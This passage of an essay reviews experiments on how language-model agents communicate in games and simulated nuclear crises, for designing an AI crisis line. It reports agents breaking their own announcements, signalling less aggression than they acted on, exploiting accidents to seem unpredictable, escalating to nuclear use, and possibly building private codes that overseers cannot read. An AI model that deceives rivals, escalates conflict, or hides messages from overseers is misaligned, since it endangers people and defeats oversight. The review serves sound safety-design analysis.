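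The same study could not reproduce the earlier negotiation-game result for the free channel. One agent had learned to hide information because sharing it brought no benefit. After a small change to the game let both agents gain from communicating, they did so. The study also distinguishes communication, which benefits both sides, from manipulation, in which the sender gains at the receiver's expense. An overseer who finds that messages affect the receiver would still need to know who benefits.

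### Fewer symbols, steadier meanings

A smaller vocabulary can make an invented code easier for people to read. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied a fully cooperative game about 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw an object, and the other had to find out two of its features, such as colour and shape, by sending two one-symbol questions and receiving two one-symbol answers.

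In every version, the agents learned to answer almost perfectly for the objects they had trained on. Kottur and colleagues then tested them on new objects, which showed whether each symbol had a meaning that the agents could reuse.

| Symbols available for answers | Possible pairs of answers | Memory of the answering agent | Both features right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,096 | Kept | 25.6% |
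| 12 | 144 | Kept | 38.5% |
| 4 | 16 | Wiped after each answer | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. With twelve, the agents had exactly enough symbols for one per colour, shape and style, but they did not use them that way. The same symbol meant different things in the first and second answers, so nobody could interpret one answer without the other.

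Consistent meanings appeared only in the last version. When the question was about colour, for example, the symbol 1 always meant blue. The 16 possible pairs of answers were just enough to cover the 16 possible combinations of two features. Wiping the answering agent's memory also prevented it from treating the second answer differently from the first. Kottur and colleagues made both changes together, so their result does not show how much either would have achieved alone.

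This supports using a short list of crisis messages. But the agents in this game produced codes that people found hard to follow whenever the channel allowed it, even though they had no reason to hide anything. An overseer who finds an unreadable pattern in a log should therefore not assume that the agents were colluding.

### Ten numbers between language models

The agents in these experiments started without any language. Language models already know many codes and conventions, so they may need less practice to develop a new one. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents play four standard games, either once or for ten rounds. In some versions, each agent had to communicate by sending exactly ten numbers, with no instructions about what the numbers should mean.

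For comparison, some agents produced ten numbers without being told to communicate, and others received numbers from a random generator. Buscemi and colleagues measured the entropy of the numbers on a scale from 0 (only one number ever appears) to 1 (every number is equally common). Their stag hunt has the same payoffs as the one-round game between the two cyber-defence agents.

| Source of the numbers | Stag hunt, one round | Stag hunt, ten rounds | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds |
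|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents communicating, ordinary decimal numbers | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Agents communicating, hexadecimal numbers | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Agents with no instruction to communicate, decimal | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Random generator, decimal | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In decimal messages, agents often repeated numbers from the payoff table. In the one-round stag hunt, where the payoff for mutual cooperation is 4, the most common number was 4, with 32.7% of the total. Hexadecimal notation, which uses the letters A to F as extra digits, led to much more varied messages.

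Messages can follow a pattern without being useful. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where a message is related to what its sender sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver does. They trained agents whose messages predicted the sender's next moves but had no effect on the other agent. Low entropy doesn't establish either property, because an agent that always sends the same symbol has the lowest possible entropy and conveys nothing. The self-interested agents that Cao and colleagues studied did almost exactly this.

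The effects on cooperation were mixed. Buscemi and colleagues told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. In one-round stag hunts between a cooperative and a selfish agent, cooperation fell whether they exchanged decimal numbers or ordinary English. The numbers may therefore have influenced decisions, but they did not help the agents coordinate. Over ten rounds, English produced more cooperation in these pairs than any of the numerical channels did.

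Buscemi and colleagues also measured how closely changes in cooperation over the ten rounds in each version matched those in the English version. The correlation with English was 0.486 when agents sent decimal messages and 0.435 when they sent none. This small difference suggests that the agents' behaviour came mostly from the games and the agents' personalities. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be better at agreeing on a code.

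Lowe and colleagues recommend testing whether a message matters by changing it and checking whether the receiver acts differently. An overseer replaying a crisis line's log could do the same, for example by replacing "test" with "holding". Some changes in behaviour would be legitimate, since a message like "withdrawing" ought to affect the receiver.

### New meanings for old messages

Agents can probably give a closed list meanings that its designers did not intend. The best evidence comes from the prosocial agents in the negotiation game, in a version where they could only exchange proposals. They did slightly worse than with no messages when games could end early, but better when they always had ten turns. The agents had not agreed on a code beforehand, but Cao and colleagues concluded that they were slowly learning to use proposals as a code for what they valued, much as bridge partners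 use bids to describe their cards. With six possible quantities for each of three items, a proposal could take 216 forms, far more than the eight entries on the crisis list.

Those agents, however, shared a reward and trained together. Rival governments would build their agents separately, and the agents would meet only when something went wrong. A shared code should therefore develop more slowly, unless both governments start from the same commercial model. The agents that exchanged ten numbers all ran on GPT-4o, and all tended to repeat payoffs. Two copies of one model might also make similar guesses about what an odd message means.

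Learning one pair's code might not help an overseer read another's. When Cao and colleagues trained one agent with five prosocial partners, the partners learned to use the symbols in quite different ways, even though they all talked to the same agent.

Meanings can also drift without collusion. Suppose B's agent sends "accident" after every stray scan, and another scan usually follows within the hour. A's agent will learn to treat "accident" as a warning of the next scan, whatever the official definition. The designers could limit this drift by regularly checking each agent's messages against its behavior, as the Department of Justice did with the airlines' ticket dates, and by retraining any agent whose messages no longer match.

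Wiping the agents' memories between incidents would make both drift and private codes less likely, but an agent whose memory was wiped during an incident might forget it had accepted a pause and attack in the middle of it. The gateway could keep a list of the commitments in force and show it to both agents before each decision. The list should leave out earlier messages, since a full log would give the agents back the history they need to build a code.

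## One-word messages between language-model agents

Language-model agents need far less than ten numbers to coordinate if they can use ordinary words. In experiments with games like the stag hunt, one word or one short sentence per round changed what the agents did. The agents could choose their own wording, so the experiments tested short messages rather than closed lists.

### "Stag"

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play a stag hunt for three rounds. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. If any agent hunted a hare instead, it got 3 points and the stag hunters got nothing. In mixed groups, each agent ran on a different model: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B or DeepSeek-V3.

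The mixed groups never cooperated without communication. When each agent could broadcast one non-binding word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7%. In groups with two pairs of agents from the same model family, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. The agents soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. "Together" and "cooperate" worked less well. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this to the fact that neither word names an action.

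Hunting the stag is worthwhile if there is at least a 30% chance that all three other players will too. If the others decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to hunt the stag, which is almost the same threshold as for the two cyber-defence agents. One word from each player was enough to bring these agents above that threshold.

An agent that hunts hare gets a payoff of 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to cooperate, unlike an attacker on the crisis line. The experiment therefore shows only that one word can solve a coordination problem between language models when none of them gains by lying.

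### More cooperation, lower payoffs

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested communication in a game where cooperation is costly. Each of four agents received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each contributed token was worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the agent that gave it. This makes the game a four-player prisoner's dilemma. After each round, an agent could also pay 1 token to take 3 from another.

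Communication raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the drop to exploitation and punishment of agents who signalled cooperation. By their payoff formula, contributions of 71% over the ten rounds in the published rules would have earned each agent about 285 tokens without punishment. Punishment would then have reduced each agent's payoff by about 158 tokens, compared with 73 without communication.

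Another result casts doubt on this comparison. When the multiplier was 4, agents that could communicate contributed everything and earned 480 tokens each. Without punishment, they should earn 800 tokens over ten such rounds and exactly 480 over six. If all the games with communication lasted only six rounds, the 127.5 tokens earned at the low multiplier would be about 21 a round, compared with 18 without communication, so communication would have raised payoffs there too.

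The rise in contributions matters for collusion either way, because a repeated dilemma in which players can punish each other has the structure of a cartel, and talk moved these agents towards cooperation in it. The perfect cooperation at the higher multiplier is weaker evidence, because each contributed token then returned exactly one token to its giver. Contributing therefore did not lower a player's payoff, so the game was no longer a dilemma.

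### One agent that lies

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, used the same stag hunt to test what happens when one player lies. They replaced one of the four agents with a script that always broadcast "stag" but hunted the hare. Each group played five rounds, and the agents could see everyone's earlier messages and choices.

Group cooperation, which requires all four to hunt the stag, inevitably fell from 77% to zero because the script never hunted it. The other agents' choices are more informative. They still hunted the stag 50% of the time, although a stag hunter could not earn anything while the script was playing. The rate was 98% in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the last.

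The average combines models that behaved very differently. After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted the hare for the rest of the game in every trial. Llama did so in 3 of 13 trials and Qwen in 2 of 15. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned an average of 2.42 points a round, while Llama and Qwen earned 0.45. In one trial, Qwen reasoned after four betrayals that the repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust", and hunted the stag again.

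El Mir and colleagues also ran the test with only two players, one of them the script. Mixtral gave up for good in all nine trials, and Qwen in none of eleven. Neither response would suit a crisis line. An agent that behaved like Mixtral could turn one stray scan into a permanent conflict, while a rival that kept sending "holding" could go on attacking an agent that behaved like Qwen. A designer would want something in between, such as an agent that accepts one "accident" message but asks for a human after the second.

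The script gained nothing by lying, because it earned 3 points a round with or without the lie. In another version, it hunted the hare only half the time and earned 2.64 points a round, slightly more than its victims' 2.37 but less than if it had always hunted the hare. The script therefore behaved more like a faulty agent or a saboteur than a rival pursuing its own interest.

Agents can also break their word by mistake. In 29 of the agents' 12,600 decisions, the written reasoning favoured one action and the agent chose the other. DeepSeek, for example, reasoned that hunting the stag was safest and then selected the hare. At that rate, an agent making one decision a minute would act against its own reasoning about three times a day, and would need some way to tell its rival that the action was a mistake.

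### Telling agents what they cannot see

El Mir and colleagues then removed the liar and limited which messages each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, the agent at the hub saw every word, and the other three saw only the hub's. The prompts explained these limits to some groups but not to others. The table shows how often all four agents hunted the stag.

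| Messages each agent could see | Limits disclosed | Limits undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 100% |
| Ring: two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Star: the hub's, or all for the hub | 0% | 80% |

Losing information alone cannot explain the collapse, since agents in the undisclosed ring missed the same messages and always cooperated. El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents who know about the limits start to worry about what the unseen players intend.

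But the prompts also differed in ways other than disclosure. The undisclosed version omitted the number of players, so an agent that saw two other words had no reason to suspect that a fourth player existed. It also omitted the past actions of unseen players. The disclosed version included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, along with the question "Is it safe to cooperate?"

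These changes seem to have mattered, because in the first row of the table both groups could see every message, yet cooperation was 30 points lower with the disclosed prompt. The further fall from 70% to 5% or zero is harder to attribute to wording, although a question about safety may be more alarming to an agent that knows it is missing something. To isolate the effect of disclosure, an experiment would have to add one sentence about the limits and change nothing else in the prompt.

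A crisis line connects only two agents, but a gateway between them may block irregular messages. An agent that knows this could wonder whether silence means that its rival sent nothing or that the gateway blocked a warning. Rival governments would struggle to hide the gateway from agents they had built themselves. To reduce the uncertainty, they could have the gateway notify both sides whenever it blocks a message, without revealing the contents. An agent could still convey a little information by triggering a notice on purpose.

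### Steady behaviour and peaceful behaviour

A crisis line should also stop agents from changing course without warning. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) measured how often agents changed their action from one round to the next. They used 19,200 pairs of agents, and each pair played ten rounds of one of four games, including a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. The prompts described the game in six ways, such as dealings between firms, friends or nations. In half the pairs, each agent sent one short sentence before every round.

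Messages cut the rate of switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and description of the players, 71 became significantly steadier and five became less steady. In all five, the prompt described the players as friends or colleagues. When it described them as nations, 13 of 16 combinations became steadier and none became less steady.

The size of the average effect depends heavily on two of the four models. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B switched more than 90% of the time, even in a game where one action was always better. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency not to repeat the last answer would produce the same pattern. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 14.5 in Gemma 2 9B and 8.3 in Falcon 3 7B. All four models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may not switch excessively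 in the first place.

Steadiness matters in a crisis because a rival has to predict what an agent will do. Suppose A's agent alternates between holding and attacking. If B's agent goes by the average, it will estimate a 50% chance of A holding, which is below the two thirds needed to make holding worthwhile. Frequent changes also make it harder to tell an accident from a policy. The claim that a scan was accidental is more believable from an agent that has held for a hundred rounds than from one that scans every other round.

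But an agent that attacks in every round is perfectly steady. Whether messages also made the agents more peaceful depends on which action they settled on. The table shows the joint outcomes in two of the games.

| Outcome | Stag hunt, no messages | Stag hunt, messages | Prisoner's dilemma, no messages | Prisoner's dilemma, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 55.9% | 82.5% | 42.2% | 72.3% |
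| Only one cooperates | 29.6% | 13.3% | 32.7% | 19.5% |
| Neither cooperates | 14.6% | 4.2% | 25.1% | 8.2% |

In this experiment, the agents mostly settled into cooperation. Mutual cooperation rose by 30 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 27 in the stag hunt. This is a problem for a designer who wants short messages to calm a crisis without helping a cartel. Among people, announcing a move usually increases cooperation in a stag hunt but does little in a prisoner's dilemma.

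The messages may instead have drawn the models towards the first option on the list, since the cooperative action had the label "A" in every game. This explanation would be less worrying, and swapping the labels would test it.

The content of the messages only partly explained the steadiness. Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions with different text in place of its partner's message. The real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and unrelated text such as "The sky is blue" reduced it by 7.4. When the prompt presented the unrelated text as a message from the partner, expected switching rose by 8.2 points, and it also rose in the other three models. Routine "test" messages might therefore make the agents on a crisis line less steady, so it may be better for the two gateways to exchange them without showing them to the agents.

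### Short is not the same as closed

The prompt in the stag hunt told agents that their one word could be "anything", so messages were short but not restricted to a closed list.

If an agent picks from about 33,000 ordinary English words, one word can carry up to 15 bits, five times as much as a choice from the eight-message list. That is more than enough to identify one of 1,000 missile silos. An agent could also invent words, and a string of ten lower-case letters can carry 47 bits.

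| What an agent may send | Estimated capacity | Where the meaning comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight listed messages | 3 bits | The designers |
| One ordinary English word | 15 bits | Common usage, or a private code |
| One sentence of 20 tokens | 60 hidden bits, at three per token | Common usage, or a private code |
| Ten numbers of up to three digits | 100 bits | The agents |

The third row matches the instructions that Lorè and colleagues gave their agents, although the software did not enforce the 20-token limit. They also told the agents not to reveal which action they would choose, whereas a designer of a crisis line would want agents to reveal it.

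The agents in the stag hunt used very little of their message capacity. If "stag" made up 73% of the messages and eight other words shared the rest equally, a message carried less than 2 bits on average. A list containing only "stag" and "hare" might have worked just as well. That would need testing, because an agent may learn something from another agent's choice of "stag" when it could have said anything. Similarly, people were less willing to trust a ready-made promise than one in the sender's own words.

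Free choice of wording can also cause misunderstandings. In one of El Mir and colleagues' groups, every agent sent "stag", but they capitalized it differently. GPT-4o reasoned that the variations "could indicate uncertainty or a lack of coordination" and hunted the hare in the first round. Allowing only one valid form for each message, the rule that keeps hidden messages out of a treaty sensor, would have prevented this too.

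A channel also stays open when its symbols are fixed but their meanings are not. Buscemi and colleagues also ran their ten-number experiment on Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Like GPT-4o, these models mostly sent a handful of numbers, often taken from the payoff table. In 21 of 60 tests on one-round games, the receiver's choice was related to the numbers it got. When a random generator produced the numbers, this happened in 0 of 53 tests. The agents therefore responded to messages whose meaning nobody had defined, though this does not show that they shared a code.

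### Experiments that come close to a closed list

No published experiment appears to have compared a closed list of messages for de-escalation with free text among language-model agents. This is surprising, since research on people usually uses fixed messages. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) observes that most earlier work on human deception in signalling games had players choose messages from a list.

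Several studies use part of the idea. In a stag hunt from *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), agents report "Stag" or "Hare" and a confidence level between 0 and 1, but they also add a sentence of justification. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) tells agents that either player may sometimes act unintentionally, which is close to the false alarm between the two cyber-defence agents, but it lets them send any one sentence. In one test from *Who Else Is In?* (2026), agents choose among three fixed messages, but the test measures whether they can collude in front of an observer.

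Fixing what a language model announces does not ensure that it will act accordingly. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned each agent a public announcement of its move, then let it choose its actual move in private. Across six games, nine models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases on average. Since the agents did not choose their announcements, this figure may overstate how readily they would break their own promises.

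In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents made their own announcements, each consisting of a stated action and some free text. Their honesty depended on the game. Groups of five GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in a dilemma about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15.3% in Weakest Link, a coordination game in which the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward. Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke none of their 1,000 announcements in Weakest Link. This fits the theory that cheap talk is more credible when the players' interests agree.

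Claude did not keep its perfect record when it played with another model. In Weakest Link, a single Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents had a deception rate of 60% when it announced first and 13% when it announced last. An agent that announces first doesn't yet know what the others will say, so in some of these cases Claude may have changed its plan after hearing them. On a crisis line, the agent that speaks first might need a way to withdraw a message before acting differently.

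Models also differed on whether to rely on an announcement, even when they all understood what it meant. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, while Claude agents announced "cheap" at first and ordered the expensive dish anyway. When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 a round and each Claude agent earned 2.62. Two governments could agree on the official meaning of "holding" and still build agents that differ in the same way.

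## Simulated crises between language models

Other experiments have language models act out a whole crisis. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had agents run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 fixed actions ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and that none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Two studies from 2026 examined more closely what agents told each other. One compared games with and without a message channel, and the other made agents declare each move as well as choose it.

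### War in the first period or hardly at all

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents play a game of up to ten periods. In each period, both agents chose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The agents knew how the outcomes ranked but saw no numerical payoffs. Attacking alone was best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and holding back while the other attacked.

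The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, but here peace could last for many periods. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 4, 2 and 0, as in the cartel example, and each peaceful period has a 50% chance of leading to another. Two agents that keep the peace expect a total of 8, while an agent that attacks a peaceful partner gets 5. Keeping the peace is therefore at least as good as attacking if the partner is at least 40% likely to do the same. The agents did not know how long the game would last, so they could reasonably play either way. GPT-5 argued that attacking would rule out the worst outcome, while Anthropic's Sonnet argued that one excellent result was not worth giving up a series of good ones.

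In one version of the game, agents could also post free-form messages in a public log. War broke out in 52 of 80 games without messages (65%) and 34 of 80 games with them (42.5%). The table shows the number of wars in 20 games per model, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Wars in silent games | Wars in games with messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 | 6 |
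| Sonnet | 0 | 0 |

The timing of the wars does not fit Chupilkin's conclusion that communication reduced conflict by letting agents signal, reassure each other and build trust. Agents could not read a message until the period after it was sent, so they made their first choice before seeing any. In games without messages, 51 of the 52 wars began in period 1, as did 33 of the 34 wars in games with messages. The games with messages had 18 fewer wars, and the whole difference arose in period 1.

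After the first period, there was almost no conflict left for messages to prevent. Of the games that survived that period, 28 of 29 without messages and 46 of 47 with messages stayed peaceful to the end.

The fall must therefore have a cause other than the content of the messages. Writing a message is an unlikely cause, because agents in the silent games also had to fill in a message field, which nobody else saw. The agents may have been more willing to hold back because they expected to be able to talk later. The description of the channel may also have made cooperation seem like the point of the game. The paper prints only the prompt for the silent game, so readers cannot check how the other prompts described the channel.

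An experiment could separate these explanations by describing the channel to the agents but delivering none of their messages. If wars still fell by a third, the cause would be the description or the expectation of talking. A second version could deliver one message before the first choice, as in the stag hunts where agents broadcast one word.

Until somebody runs such tests, the experiment provides little evidence about which vocabulary a crisis line needs. The fall happened before any agent had read any text, so a closed list might have produced the same fall as free text. The game also ended at the first attack, so no agent had to explain an accident or decide whether to believe an explanation.

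The channel did not protect peaceful agents from surprise attack either. In silent games, 25 wars began with one agent attacking while the other held back, compared with 27 in games with messages. The fall in wars came from those that both agents started at once, which dropped from 27 to 7. Some of that drop is expected, because two attacks are less likely to coincide when fewer agents attack.

### Promises that arrived too late

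GPT-5 Mini often promised to do nothing "this period" and asked the other agent to do the same. The other agent read the promise only after the period was over. By then it already knew that the sender had not attacked, because an attack would have ended the game. The message was informative only if the other agent took it as a promise about the next period too.

GPT-5 proposed rules for keeping the peace in 29.2% of its messages. In one game, it suggested that an agent that wanted to stop cooperating should give a turn's notice, so that both agents could attack at the same time. Another time, it promised never to attack without first declaring "ATTACK NEXT ROUND".

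A designer could add such a warning to a closed list as a single entry. But an agent would have no reason to send it, because it would turn a surprise attack, the attacker's best outcome, into a mutual attack, which is worse than peace. An agent that wanted war would keep quiet, as committed aggressors do in the arms-race model. The rule might still help two agents that both want peace by making restraint the expected behaviour.

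GPT-5 also argued openly for attacking in 48.6% of its messages. Chupilkin describes one game in which one agent proposed cooperating and the other responded, "I'm attacking now". If this exchange happened in period 1, as nearly all the wars did, neither agent had seen the other's message when it wrote its own.

### What the nuclear leaders could say

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used a more elaborate simulation, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six crisis games and each model played itself once, making 21 games in total. Every turn, an agent assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then produced a signal stating what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal.

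The agents chose their actions from a ladder of 30 steps, running from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. They saw a description of each step but not its score, which ranged from −95 to 1,000.

The agents' signals were less restricted. The paper's appendices show that each signal had three parts: an intended step on the ladder, a conditional statement such as a threat to retaliate, and a short public statement. Agents worded the last two themselves. Their rivals could evidently read at least some of this text, because Claude commented on GPT-5.2's "strong conditional statements". The vocabulary was therefore a closed list with free text attached, which agents could use to apologize or propose a truce.

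The timing of signals was again a problem. One passage in the appendices describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but another specifies that a rival sees them only in the following turn, by when it has also seen the action. A signal could help the rival judge the sender's honesty, but could not warn it about the move the signal described.

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points on the ladder.

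| Model | Action matched signal | Action was more aggressive | Action was less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

A 50-point margin is generous at the lower end of the ladder. "Military Posturing" (large exercises) scores 40 and "Major Conventional Operations" (a full-scale assault) scores 80, so a leader who announced exercises and then invaded would count as honest. Above the nuclear threshold, the steps are further apart, and moving up one step usually counts as a mismatch.

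### Honest at low stakes, deceptive at high stakes?

Payne argues that Claude deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Claude's signals matched 84% of its actions below 200 points. But 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 points were more aggressive than it had signalled, as were 60% of those above 500.

Part of this pattern comes from sorting turns by the action Claude took. If Claude signalled a low step but took a high one, the turn went into the high-stakes group, so that group was bound to contain many of the turns in which Claude exceeded its signal and few in which it fell short. The generous margin at low levels also widens the contrast.

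The delay also makes it hard to see how the signals could have deceived anyone about the current move. In one game against GPT-5.2, Claude signalled that it would deploy tactical nuclear weapons but instead threatened to destroy cities, a jump of six steps. This happened on turn 40, the last of the game, so GPT-5.2 could not have acted on the signal. Claude's stated reason, that its military position was catastrophic, explains the escalation but not the misleading signal.

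The models reasoned about their reputations. Gemini called its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". In a crisis over the survival of its government, GPT-5.2 mostly threatened more than it carried out for 18 turns. On turn 19 it signalled a series of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing the gap between GPT-5.2's words and its actions. Gemini could not see the honest signal in time, and might not have believed it after so many empty threats.

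An agent's record of honesty could be dangerous as well as useful on a crisis line that delivered messages before the moves they described, because a rival might believe a later lie. The Learned Deviator in Diplomacy kept over 99% of its contracts and broke the rest when it had most to gain. Payne's results suggest that language models can reason about reputation in the same way, but they do not show that the models were honest in order to make a later lie more believable.

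### Forty-six accidents and no explanation

Payne also built in accidental escalation, the kind of event a crisis line is meant to deal with. Whenever an agent chose a step at or above nuclear signalling, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with one up to three steps higher. The agent then learned that the escalation was accidental, but its rival saw only the action. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

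The software prompted agents to consider telling their rivals about an accident. None said explicitly that one of its escalations was unintended, so the experiment cannot show whether a rival would have believed such a message.

Rivals received no explanation for the accidents and treated them as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Some agents decided to exploit the confusion. GPT-5.2 treated one of its own accidents as a "madman" window, in which its rival might think it unpredictable. In another game, Gemini planned to use the same impression of unpredictability to secure its territorial gains.

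Accidents may account for a large share of the apparent dishonesty. The percentages in the table above imply that about 105 actions were more aggressive than their signals. If those figures use the actions after accidental escalation, as Payne's account of GPT-5.2's turn 19 does, up to 46 of the 105 could have been accidents. An honest "accident" message would then have been valuable, because a rival that saw an agent exceed its signal could not be sure whether it had done so deliberately or by accident.

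An apology could also have come too late. A critique posted on LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that accidents could only escalate a crisis. In two of the three games that reached strategic nuclear war, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step before an accident moved it to the top of the ladder. Both games ended immediately, so it had no turn in which to explain. But at least 16 of the 46 accidents must have happened before the last turn of a game, and no model explained those either.

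A designer could have the software send the "accident" message automatically instead of leaving the decision to the agent. In the simulation, the software could have sent it whenever the action it carried out differed from the one the agent had chosen. A real control system could do the same when a machine departs from its orders. This would not help in the false alarm between the two cyber-defence agents, because B's agent meant to scan the server and only the effect on A was accidental.

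### Eight ways to back down

The ladder included eight concessions, and no agent chose any of them in any game. They ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and several were withdrawals of different sizes. One was to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire, which is close to "request pause" on the list for the cyber-defence agents. The mildest move any agent made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times (6.9% of choices).

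These crises therefore continued because the agents were unwilling to concede, not because they lacked the words to end them. They could choose a ceasefire from a menu or suggest one in their own words, but the simulation gave them little reason to concede.

The side that chose the higher step on the ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, so a side that proposed a ceasefire while the other launched an assault lost ground. A lead of five points won the game. Because territory was zero-sum, no settlement could have left both sides better off on the only measure that decided most games, and cheap talk is of little use to players whose interests are completely opposed.

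The written scenarios also gave an agent that took them seriously good reason to think a concession would be a mistake. According to one, backing down would cost a leader its allies. According to another, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation.

The same rules and vocabulary could produce very different crises. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played itself in a contest between a rising power and a declining one, nuclear weapons were first used on turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7.

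Deadlines also changed the agents' willingness to fight. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, reaching the level of tactical nuclear use in every one. The two sets of games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Chupilkin varied only the deadline. When agents in silent games knew there would be exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. Dividing a permanent crisis line into sessions with a fixed end, as the cryptographic protocol for poker would require, could therefore make agents more willing to fight.

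Limiting the available responses can matter in other settings too. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real states by choosing from fixed options. On arms control, the only options were to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

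Those models were willing to cooperate in a way that the menu did not allow. An agent that can only send "accept" or "refuse" might likewise refuse a pause that it would have accepted if the pause lasted half an hour or if its rival withdrew first. A designer could add a few conditional messages, but each would also make it easier for the agents to bargain over other things.

### Changing the prompt instead

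If agents are unwilling to back down, a government can try to change the agent instead of the channel. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, and the same 27 actions. They tested several short additions to the prompt in ten simulations each and scored escalation, giving the most points to nuclear attacks and negative points to peaceful moves.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
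|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Ask for private thoughts on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Make the model's output less random | 3.33 | 48% |

The most effective addition was to have each agent, before it acted, write a private note of up to 250 words on ways to reduce risk. A roughly 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Having to think about de-escalation seems to have helped the agents more than learning about it.

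This result supports the view that willingness matters, because behaviour changed a good deal while the available actions stayed the same. Unlike a crisis line, a private prompt also opens no new channel through which agents could collude.

The de-escalation prompt reduced escalation but did not stop it. By the last day, the average score had risen to 6.5 with the prompt, compared with 11.1 without it. The study used one small model and one starting scenario, and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals.

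All eight nations also received the same prompt. Rival governments would write their own prompts, and neither could easily check the other's. If only one side prompted its agent to consider de-escalation, the other might take advantage. Something similar happened to GPT-5.2 in the open-ended crises, where opponents escalated in response to its restraint. A government also cannot use its agent's prompt to tell a rival that a particular scan was an accident, so prompts could complement a channel but not replace one.

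Payne asked the agents to consider disclosing accidents, but they ignored the suggestion. A firm instruction to report every accident within one turn might have worked better, but Payne did not test one.

### From simulated leaders to deployed agents

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models are evidence about the models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They suggest that the models may be aggressive because they reproduce a bias in the texts they learned from. Writing on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats and resolve, and covers much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies tested it.

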